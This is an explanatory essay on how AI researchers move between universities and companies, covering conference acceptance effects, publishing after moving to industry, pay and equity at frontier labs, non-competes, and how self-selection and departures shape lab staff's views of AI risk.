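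Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, to separate the effect of publication from the author's ambitions. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions and referees' reports along with the accepted papers. Three or four referees usually score each submission from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning a marginal accept. ICLR accepts most papers with high average scores and rejects most with low ones. For papers in between, the decision depends a good deal on which editor handles them. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS in which a second review would have rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

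Two students can write equally good papers, but only one of the papers may be accepted. If the student whose paper is accepted is more likely to go to Google afterwards, the acceptance itself probably helped.

The study covers nearly 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and were not already at one of the six firms. The main estimates use about 5,700 of them, whose careers are recorded from five years before the conference to three years after. Miserocchi and colleagues measured how much employment at the six firms rose among accepted authors after the conference, then subtracted the rise among rejected authors.

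The raw difference was 2.4 percentage points. But rejected papers typically scored 4, compared with just over 6 for accepted ones, and the two groups of authors also differed in background. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones. They set the weights so that the two groups had the same average age, education, job history and publication record, and the same typical and lowest referee scores. A rejected student whose paper scored 6 counts for much more in this comparison than one whose paper scored 3.

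With these weights, the estimate rose to 4.4 points. For every 1,000 authors whose first submission ICLR accepted, about 44 more worked at one of the six firms over the next three years than would have after a rejection. The effect grew from 29 per thousand after one year to between 45 and 67 per thousand in the two years after that. These numbers are fairly rough, as the margin of error around the 44 runs from about 15 to 72 and overlaps with the range for the raw estimate. The accepted papers also still had slightly higher average scores after weighting (6.5 against 6.2), so a small part of the effect may come from better papers.

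Students and postdocs gained most, at 57 per thousand, compared with 17 per thousand for people with established university jobs. The lasting effect was mainly among men. Companies seem to use an acceptance much as a tenure committee does, as evidence of ability they can't observe directly. This evidence matters most when the candidate has little else to show. The ICLR programme is therefore useful to recruiters, and companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor the conference and have a booth there.

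The study counts only the six big firms, so an engineer who leaves OpenAI for Google adds to the 44, but a student who goes from a university to OpenAI or Anthropic does not. The figure may badly understate how much a good paper helps someone get into a frontier lab, but the study cannot show whether it does.

### Papers and patents after a move

Companies hire AI researchers partly for their papers, but the researchers publish less after they move. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left for industry with people who moved between universities, and found that those who left for industry published about 65% fewer papers a year by the third year. They had been writing about two a year before they moved. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%.

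Patents, by contrast, rose by 530%, though from a low base. The leavers had averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, and the increase brought that to about one every two and a half years. The estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a doubling to an eighteen-fold rise. The direction is clear enough, though, and it makes sense, because a patent lets a company disclose an idea while keeping the right to profit from it, whereas publishing a paper lets competitors use it too.

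Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall using different data, comparing people who moved to the six firms with people who started tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing 57% less than they would have if their output had followed the same path as the tenure-track group's. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. Across everyone who moved, they estimated that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer-science papers a year.

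They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and give two reasons for caution. Researchers who hope to join a big firm may write more papers just before they apply. If so, some of the later fall in output would have happened anyway, and the loss is smaller than calculated. But the people who joined the firms were already increasing their output faster than the tenure-track group, and if this would have continued at a university, the loss is larger.

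The comparison probably exaggerates the loss as well. It assumes that the people who went to Google or Meta would otherwise have started on the tenure track, where new hires are under more pressure to publish than almost anyone else in science. But only 15% of recent graduates got tenure-track jobs, so many of those who joined the two companies would more likely have become postdocs or gone to a smaller company.

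Papers also vary in value. Ben, the hypothetical researcher who spent his six years on small, safe projects, could have stopped publishing without much harm to the field. If companies mainly cut papers like his, the loss in knowledge would be much smaller than the loss in papers.

The evidence on quality is mixed. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, by Jurowetzki and colleagues, matched researchers who left for industry with similar ones who stayed, and found that the leavers' citations rose at first but that this advantage faded over time. Jurowetzki, Hain and two colleagues later reported in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that research tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people at the six firms became less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited, but slightly more likely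 to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations. One explanation is that companies let staff publish a few prominent results and keep the rest in-house, though differences in the samples and comparison groups could also explain the mixed results.

The loss to universities also depends on who leaves. According to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* on Schneier on Security, a 2025 paper modelled career moves using almost seven million papers. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave for industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, so it is a poor guide to the typical researcher, but it suggests that universities are losing many of the people they would most like to promote.

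When a company keeps research to itself, its own models may improve just as quickly, or more quickly if the researcher has better equipment. People outside the company lose out, including students, smaller firms and academics who would like to check its claims. Miserocchi and colleagues worry especially about security and robotics, where publications also fell sharply, because independent researchers help check whether systems are safe to use. Akcigit and colleagues think universities are well placed to do long-term safety work that companies may neglect. Universities can do this only if enough capable people stay, and probably only if they have access to models worth studying.

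### From AI research to general AI

Neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Miserocchi and colleagues recorded whether anyone was working on general AI, and Jurowetzki and colleagues relied on publications too broad to show it. Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a related field, such as data science or mathematical optimisation, than in anything else. Their count of AI researchers in industry may therefore include a statistician who helps a hospital read X-rays, but it leaves out an engineer who trains the largest models at a frontier lab and has never published a paper.

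The two papers also contain very little about the years in which the frontier labs became the main competitors for the best-known researchers. The employment data of Akcigit and colleagues cover only the United States and stop in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Miserocchi and colleagues have career records up to 2023, but the ICLR authors they studied had all submitted by 2020. Both papers describe the labour market that supplied the frontier labs with staff.

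A 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, cited by Akcigit and colleagues, documented industry's growing dominance over both the inputs and the outputs of AI research. Today in the Markets' *Risk of 'industrial capture' looms over AI revolution* used the article to argue that a handful of companies and individuals controlled much of the field's resources and knowledge. Industry still dominated in 2025, when companies produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models, according to Segye Ilbo's report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

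Whether governments could do much about this depends partly on why researchers leave universities. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public access to compute and data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. If most researchers leave because they need bigger computers, a government could keep many of them there by buying chips, but if they leave for the salary, the chips would mostly help those who were going to stay anyway.

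## Pay, shares and job moves between AI companies

AI companies recruit researchers from universities and from one another. In 2025 and 2026 they offered a few researchers more than most start-ups are worth, though there was no general shortage of applicants. Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates for jobs at Anthropic were spending more than $4,000 on private coaching.

### Why a few researchers cost so much

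Companies pay most for experience of training very large models, which few people have. Aaron Sines, a recruiter at the agency Razoroo, estimated that 1,000 people, or 2,000 at most, can develop a large general-purpose model and get it ready for release. His estimate appears in Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* (roughly, "$14.3 billion for Scale AI, over $200 million for Pang: the fight for AI talent at takeover prices"). Recruiters benefit when talent looks scarce, so the number may be too low. But the experience is certainly hard to get. Anyone with a decent computer can learn to train a small model, but people need to work for a company that owns tens of thousands of chips to learn what goes wrong at that scale.

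Much of this knowledge is also unwritten. Papers and code seldom record which training data a team threw away, which experiments made no difference, or what the team would change next time. A researcher from the team can quickly tell a new employer to skip an idea that the team spent three months testing.

The value of such advice depends on how much the employer is spending. Suppose a company plans to spend $1 billion training a model and thinks there is a 20% chance it will fail. An experienced researcher who can halve that risk saves the company $100 million on average. At a company spending $1 million, the same skill saves $100,000. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the combined 2025 AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion, so even small improvements in how these companies use their machines are worth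 a lot.

Colleagues also tend to follow a person who leaves. A company that hires the head of a team may get several team members too, and will pay the head more if it expects this.

### Meta's hiring campaign

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began contacting researchers himself to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory. On 12 June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Scale AI remained independent, but its co-founder Alexandr Wang and some of its staff moved to Meta, where Wang became the first chief AI officer.

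About two weeks later, news came out that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, were going to Meta. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was going too. Reports followed within days that four more OpenAI researchers would join them, and Meta launched the laboratory on 30 June. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told his staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He said that he and other leaders were talking day and night to people with offers from Meta, and that OpenAI was revising its pay.

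The investment and the moves are well established, but the terms offered to individuals are much less certain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even larger annual pay. People at Meta replied that he was exaggerating by presenting this as a normal offer, and Beyer said he had not received such a bonus. These statements could all be true, since Altman was talking about some employees and Beyer only about himself. Both companies also had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman could make people who left OpenAI look greedy by quoting a high figure, and Meta did not want future recruits to expect $100 million.

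The press reported that Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who ran the team building Apple's AI models, more than $200 million over several years, far more than Apple paid any of its senior executives except Tim Cook. Sanders and Schneier cite another press report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up training AI agents to use computers. That is $62.5 million a year, more than 20 times the pay needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry in 2021, adjusted for inflation.

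Pang accepted, and Mark Lee, Tom Gunter and Bowen Zhang followed him from the same team. About 12 leading researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation during 2025, a serious loss when Pang's team had only 50 to 60 people. But some went to OpenAI, Cohere or xAI, so not all of them were following Pang. A leader's departure may also convince colleagues that the project is in trouble and so give them a reason to leave, whichever company they join.

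### Buying a company for its staff

Meta's deal with Scale AI resembles several others in which a large company paid a start-up mainly to get its people. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his company, Inflection, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's technology. That August Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, through which it rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a company that made coding tools, and hire its leaders.

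Sanders and Schneier call these deals "reverse-acquihires". In an ordinary acquihire, one company buys the whole of another for its staff, as Google did with DNNresearch in 2013. In a reverse-acquihire, it hires the staff it wants without buying the company. This is quicker than a takeover and may avoid a review by competition authorities, though Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

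These sums are a poor guide to what the people were worth, because each deal also included a licence or a stake in a business. The deals also show a risk for anyone who joins a start-up for its shares. If the founders leave for Google, the remaining staff may own part of a company that has lost the people who made it valuable.

### Leaving again

Meta had trouble keeping some of the people it hired. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI within weeks of joining the new laboratory. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for years, left around the end of 2025 to start his own company. The problem began before the hiring campaign. Earlier in 2025, the venture-capital firm SignalFire had put Meta's retention rate at 64%, compared with 80% at Anthropic.

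Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost co-founders to two larger rivals. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with their colleague Sam Schoenholz. At about the same time, David Silver left Google DeepMind to start a company. He had led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Pay alone is unlikely to explain his decision, because a founder usually gives up a large salary for shares that may end up worthless.

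News coverage makes job moves between AI companies look more common than they are, because reporters rarely write about researchers who turn down an offer and stay.

### From a promise of shares to money

Employees usually get equity as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $3 and the share is worth $30, the option is worth $27 to someone who uses it now. An RSU is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually staying at the company long enough.

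At a typical technology company, employees' shares vest over four years. Anyone who leaves before the end of the first year gets none, a rule known as a cliff. After that year, some shares vest every month or quarter. Employees may owe tax on them, and those with options must also pay the exercise price.

She then needs a buyer. She can sell shares in Meta or Google on any trading day. If the company is private, she normally has to wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares from staff, or for a stock market listing. Even after a listing, a lock-up agreement may stop her from selling for some months.

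Clara, a hypothetical researcher, has RSUs worth $4 million that will vest evenly over the next two years. A rival offers her the same salary and $4 million of its own shares, but these vest over four years, so she would earn $2 million of them in the first two years instead of the $4 million she would earn by staying. To make up the difference, the rival could add a $2 million signing bonus or double the grant to $8 million. It may have to offer even more, because she would face a new cliff and might not like the job.

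Now suppose the share price of Clara's employer triples. She was promised a fixed number of shares, so her unvested RSUs are now worth $12 million. The table shows what she would already own and what she would lose if she left at different times.

| Time from now | Loses by leaving, price unchanged | Loses by leaving, price tripled | Already owns, price tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4m | $12m | $0 |
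| 1 year | $2m | $6m | $6m |
| 18 months | $1m | $3m | $9m |
| 2 years | $0 | $0 | $12m |

At the start, the rival has to replace $6 million a year to hire Clara, when $2 million a year would have been enough before the share price rose, even though her skills haven't changed. Her employer doesn't have to do anything to keep her, and she would be foolish to leave for an ordinary offer.

Two years later Clara has $12 million before tax and no further payout to wait for. At a return of 4%, the money would bring in $480,000 a year, almost enough to replace the $500,000 that the researcher in the earlier example would give up to choose her own topics. The rise in the share price kept Clara in the job, but it has now made her much harder to keep, because she could afford to go back to a university, start a company or stop working.

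Employers try to prevent this by granting new shares every year, so that some are always unvested. But a new grant is set at the current share price, and another $1 million a year may not matter much to someone who already has $12 million. If the share price falls, Clara's unvested shares lose value and a rival can hire her for less, so companies often grant extra shares after a bad year.

### OpenAI's stock pay

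The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, far more than earlier technology companies had paid before going public. Individual amounts may differ hugely, for example between a leading researcher and a new member of the finance team.

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such sales make it easier for people to leave, but they also help a private company compete for staff with Meta, whose employees can sell their shares as soon as they vest.

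OpenAI also made its vesting rules more generous. In April 2025 it cut the time new employees must work before any shares vest from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff it was removing this waiting period altogether. A recruit like Clara, who would be giving up shares elsewhere, would therefore no longer leave with nothing if she lost her job after five months. The drawback for OpenAI is that a disappointed recruit can now leave after a few months and keep some shares.

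A company sometimes keeps some control over employees' shares after they vest. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that could have made former staff lose their vested equity if they criticised the company.

### Anthropic's share registration and listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, shows how much equity the staff of a frontier lab hold. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting the cost of exercising them. Options worth $50.1 billion, or 51% of the total, had vested and could be exercised.

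The average exercise price was $2.89. Companies normally set the exercise price at the share's value on the grant date, so most of these options probably date from when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of what it is now. The workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, which means at least four in five employees had been there for less than two years. The option wealth therefore probably belongs mainly to a minority of early staff, including some who have left. The filing does not give individual holdings, so nobody can work out from it how many employees are worth $100 million.

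Many newer employees presumably have RSUs instead. Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of RSU costs to record in its accounts, over an average of about 2.1 years. Accountants normally value RSUs at the share price on the grant date, so these awards could be worth far more than that to the staff waiting for them.

In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer in which current and former staff and some other shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. The company went public on 19 November at $83 a share, 3.2 times the April price. Those who sold in the tender offer missed that gain on the shares they sold, but they had cash in April and did not know that the listing would succeed.

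Anthropic's shares opened higher still, at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had sold $81.3 billion of shares in an offering that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record.

Anthropic staff can sell their shares only in stages. Eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their covered shares on the first day and can sell a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* adds that the first-day limit came to 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, and that some holders can sell more on four dates over the following 76 days. These are maximum amounts, and many people will keep their shares. The seven co-founders must wait longer. They can sell up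 to 29% of their covered holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if sooner, and most of the rest up to six months later.

Companies more commonly lock up everyone's shares for 180 days and then release them together, as Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains. The whole staff can then cash out, and may think about leaving, at the same time. Anthropic's schedule spreads the sales out, but it has less effect on retention than it might seem, because a lock-up only delays the sale of shares people already own, whereas vesting makes them stay to earn their shares. An early employee whose options have vested could resign and still sell on the same dates as her former colleagues.

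Anthropic listed losing key staff as a risk to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Fortune had reported in August that the company was worried about money taking precedence over its mission, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that the wealth AI creates could "break society". Larger grants may keep people from leaving, but they also make the company more attractive to people who mainly want the money.

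It is too early to know whether the listing will cause many people to leave. Newer employees have a strong reason to stay, because their unvested shares were worth far more in November than in the spring. Anthropic is more likely to lose its earliest employees, who have been training its models the longest.

### What a rival learns from a new hire

When a researcher changes jobs, her new employer gets some of what she learned at her old job. Suppose Lab B needs nine months to match a model that Lab A has just finished, and would spend five of those on ideas that Lab A has already tried and abandoned. If a researcher from Lab A joins Lab B and says which ideas to skip, Lab B can catch up in four months.

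A researcher who moves to a rival company may pass on what she learned at her old one without taking any documents. American law forbids her to take trade secrets, and companies do sue over them, but it's difficult to stop her from using her general skill and judgement. If a new colleague proposes an experiment that she has seen fail, he will learn something even from her sceptical look.

Research on other industries supports the idea that know-how moves with people. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu used patents to follow engineers who moved between semiconductor firms, and checked whether the new employer then built on the old one's inventions. The new employer was more likely to do so when the engineer knew about something it did not already do well, and when she worked outside its main area of business. It was less likely to do so when it had settled habits.

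This suggests that a lab trying to catch up may gain more from a hire than a leading lab would. It also suggests that Meta could have hired excellent people from OpenAI and still learned less than it hoped, if its own teams were used to fixed ways of working. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because they leave out the unwritten knowledge that AI companies are paying for.

Some know-how belongs to a group rather than to any one member. A researcher who understands how to schedule training runs may depend on software that another team maintains and on a colleague who knows why the chips overheat. Hiring several people together, as Meta did with the three from Zurich, helps keep some of this shared know-how intact. But the new group still has to work with unfamiliar code, and it needs time to rebuild the tools and support its members used to rely on.

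Labs also learn from each other without hiring anyone, by reading papers, testing rival products and talking to people at parties. If a lab would have heard within a month that an idea had failed, a $100 million recruit who brings that news saves it only a month on that idea. No one has measured how much of a frontier lab's lead disappears when a researcher leaves. It would be hard to do, because labs poach most actively when they are also buying more chips, and either could explain a rival's gains.

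### Non-compete terms

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for a set period after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's business.

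Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain. The company kept paying them during this time, but their knowledge still went out of date. In the example of the two labs, a researcher who has to wait six months arrives when Lab B has only three months of catching up left, so she can save it at most three months instead of five. If she has to wait a year, Lab B will have matched the model before she arrives.

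Two studies suggest that these terms reduce job moves. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. California differs from other states in many ways. The pattern did not appear in other industries there, so they thought something particular to computing must also matter.

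The evidence from Michigan is stronger. In 1985 the state repealed an old law and, apparently by accident, began to allow non-competes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that Michigan inventors then became less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. The effect was greater for people with skills specific to one firm or a narrow technical field, which reasonably describes people who train frontier models.

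Non-competes may make a company more willing to train people and tell them its secrets, because they can't take what they learn straight to a competitor. But AI companies have grown fast in California, which generally doesn't enforce non-competes, so it is hard to argue that they need this protection to invest. Non-competes also weaken researchers' position when they negotiate pay, since an employer has less reason to match an offer that a researcher can't accept for a year.

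British non-competes may not even keep knowledge in Britain, because researchers who want to be able to change employers can take their first job in California instead.

### Does very high pay harm science?

Sanders and Schneier think the largest pay offers are based on the legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly achieves ten times as much as her colleagues. They cite as counterevidence a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that work by larger groups had more impact, even after allowing for self-citation. The average size of the teams behind Nobel laureates' papers has also grown. They conclude that the money spent on a few stars would do more good if it went into institutions that outlast any one person, such as the collaboration that detected gravitational waves.

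They also worry that universities will lose curious researchers and independent critics, but do not want universities to bid against companies for them. They would raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs, limit the pay of star professors, and use intellectual freedom to attract people. Studies they cite suggest that researchers in industry accept about 20% less pay in exchange for the right to publish.

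A company could reply that teamwork is a reason to pay some people very well. The study of papers compares large teams with small ones, and gives little evidence about what happens when one member of a large team is replaced. A researcher who makes 500 colleagues and $1 billion of chips slightly more productive can be worth $62.5 million a year without being a lone genius. Cutting that pay would not free much money for institutions, because it is about one six-thousandth of what the four big companies spent on AI in 2025. Google DeepMind, which Sanders and Schneier praise for its protein-structure work, is itself a company that competes for expensive staff.

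This reply convincingly explains why companies pay so much, but it doesn't show that science benefits. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, part of Meta's gain is OpenAI's loss. Similarly, two football clubs can bid a striker's price up to £100 million without increasing the number of goals scored in the league. The bidding does some good if the researcher gets better equipment, spreads useful knowledge or inspires others to learn the same skills, but it does harm if she stops publishing or teaching.

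Sanders and Schneier's advice to universities also does little for researchers who leave to get more compute. Their best example is Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its builders were not trying to match the frontier labs.

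## How beliefs about AI affect who joins and who leaves

Two researchers with the same skills and job offers may choose differently because they disagree about general AI. One who thinks it is a century away won't care much about a lab's promise to build it, while one who thinks it is close and dangerous may refuse to help, or may join in the hope of making it safer. These choices could leave a frontier lab with staff whose views differ from those of other AI researchers, even if the lab never asks applicants what they think.

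### Who joins

Suppose 1,000 researchers each estimate the chance that general AI will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 6% and 14%. A lab offers everyone a job, and only those with estimates below 10% accept.

About 500 people join. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations below the mean, so the joiners average about 10 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8%, while those who refuse average about 13.2%. A new employee who asked around the office would find nobody above 10%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI or changed their mind.

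People don't all apply the same cut-off. If people with estimates below 10% were only three times as likely to join as those with estimates above it, the average estimate among joiners would be about 8.4%.

Self-selection can also have the opposite effect, leaving a lab with staff who are more worried about general AI than the people who stayed away. This is because people who doubt that general AI is feasible have little reason to fear it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of general AI in her lifetime, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall risk at 2%. Someone who thinks these chances are 80% and 10% puts it at 8%, and may also be more interested in joining the lab.

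People may also accept a high risk if they think their own work reduces it. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% might join a lab because she thinks it would be 26% without her. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". So lab staff probably differ from other researchers more in whether they think the risk is worth taking than in how large they think it is.

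### Who leaves

Departures can also change a group's average opinion. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, tried to explain why some cults become more fervent after a prophecy fails. He suggested that the doubters leave first, so the members who remain are more fervent on average. The usual explanation is that members who have given away their property can't bear to admit they were wrong. He took the name from physics, where the fastest atoms escape from a trap and the average energy of the rest falls.

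If ten people at a lab put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, their average is 11%. If the three most worried people leave, the average falls to 8%. Yudkowsky thought the remaining members might then become more extreme themselves, as they hear fewer objections and encourage one another. The person at 14%, who used to have three colleagues more worried than she was, is now the most worried and may find it harder to speak up.

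The first effect is simple arithmetic, but Yudkowsky's evidence for the second is anecdotal. He cites Ayn Rand's followers, who reportedly became more fanatical after a scandal split them, and a mailing list that moved left after most of its libertarians quit. He also cites *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group that expected a flying saucer. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from newly opened archives that the group had actually abandoned its beliefs and broken up soon after the prophecy failed.

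To measure these effects at a lab, someone would have to survey the same people before and after the departures. Suppose a lab has 100 staff whose estimates of the risk from AI average 12%. Twenty people whose estimates average 20% leave, so the average among the remaining 80 is 10%. Over the next year, the average among these 80 falls to 9%, and the lab hires 80 more people who average 7%. The new average is 8%. Of the four-point fall, two points come from departures, one from people changing their minds and one from hiring. An outsider who knew only that the average had fallen from 12% to 8% could not work out how much each contributed.

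### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several senior colleagues left to start Anthropic. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's new hires* reports that he has consistently described his departure as a disagreement over principles. He said it was "incredibly unproductive" to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

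The departures from OpenAI resemble evaporative cooling, since people who disagreed with the company's direction stopped arguing and left. But Amodei gave this explanation while running Anthropic, which uses it to attract recruits. Press accounts have also described personal conflicts among OpenAI's leaders at the time.

The departures may not have changed average opinion at OpenAI very much. Suppose 12 people leave a company of 120, roughly the scale of the split. If the average estimate had been 10% across the whole company and 20% among the leavers, the average among those who stayed would fall only to 8.9%. The effect on senior meetings could have been much larger, because several of the people who left were leaders.

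OpenAI also hired more people who worried about safety. Jan Leike, a safety researcher from DeepMind, joined in January 2021, just after Amodei left. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured so far.

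Anthropic's founding may have affected recruitment in the longer term, because it gave researchers who wanted to work on the largest models but distrusted OpenAI somewhere else to apply. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were more likely to move from OpenAI or DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. Some presumably preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but the company was also growing quickly and its shares were rising in value.

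### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the superalignment team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in April, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached general AI. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of general AI and that only about 16 were left.

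If Kokotajlo's count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months. The company had well over 1,000 employees by then, so 14 departures could hardly have changed its average opinion. But they could have mattered a great deal in a meeting about whether a model was safe to release, where perhaps two of the ten people had previously been likely to object.

The people who left gave different reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said that he wanted to concentrate on safety research, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build general AI safely, and then founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Their public statements may be incomplete, because OpenAI's exit terms, which it later dropped, meant that former staff could lose their shares for criticising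 the company.

A confidential survey from early 2024 would be good evidence of evaporative cooling if it showed that the safety researchers who later left OpenAI had given higher estimates of the risk than teammates who stayed, or had trusted the company's leaders less. It would also help to know how many people left other teams over the same months, since many companies wanted to hire OpenAI staff of every kind. Nobody has published data like this.

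### The unilateralist's curse

When Amodei and his colleagues left, they created another organisation that could decide for itself whether to build a dangerous system. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation, in which several well-meaning groups can each take some action alone, such as publishing how to make a virus more infectious. Each group has to estimate whether the action would help or harm, and the action happens if even one group is optimistic enough to go ahead.

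Suppose the action would in fact be harmful, and each of N independent groups has a probability p of wrongly going ahead. The chance that a given group holds back is 1 − p, so the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one group takes it is 10% with one group, 27% with three and 65% with ten.

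However, frontier labs do not decide independently, because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train similar models. If ten groups each had a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead and always reached the same conclusion, the chance of at least one going ahead would be only 10%. But if one did, all ten would, and there would be no dissenting group to warn anyone. On average, one group would make the mistake whether or not the groups decided independently.

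Unlike thinking alike, sharing information can make each group's judgement more accurate. Suppose each group's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a normally distributed error, and each group acts if its estimate is positive. The table gives the chance that at least one of the ten groups wrongly goes ahead, again with p = 0.1. In the right-hand column, the groups average their estimates and all follow the average.

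| | Each group decides alone | The groups follow their average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 65% | 0.003% |
| Half of the error variance is shared | 40% | 4% |
| Identical errors | 10% | 10% |

Pooling results works very well when groups make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. For example, ten labs that trust the same flawed safety test would gain nothing by comparing results.

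People can also mistake shared evidence for independent evidence. In *A potential problem with group epistemics*, the blogger quevivasbien uses a question about AGI to describe how people rely on each other's opinions without considering the evidence behind them. If an engineer's ten closest colleagues all think general AI is near because they have seen the same chart, she should count their opinions as one piece of evidence, not ten.

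Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, or agree to act only if most of them approve. A group that can't talk to the others can still ask why nobody else has gone ahead. If nine competent teams have declined the same opportunity, the tenth should probably lower its opinion of the idea.

These remedies are harder to apply to general AI. A company may go ahead because it expects a rival to do so, even if it thinks everyone would be better off waiting. Competition law can also make it risky for companies to agree on a common pace.

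The majority can also be wrong to hold back. University researchers avoided general AI and neglected deep learning for decades, and it took a few stubborn groups to show what neural networks could do. If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of recognising a good but unpopular idea, a rule requiring a majority would almost always block it. Such a rule makes the most sense when one group's mistake would harm everybody and nobody could undo it.

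### Surveys of researchers and lab staff

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers' views on risk, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, because some people gave much higher numbers. Real opinions therefore cluster near zero with a long tail of higher estimates, unlike the bell curve in the earlier example.

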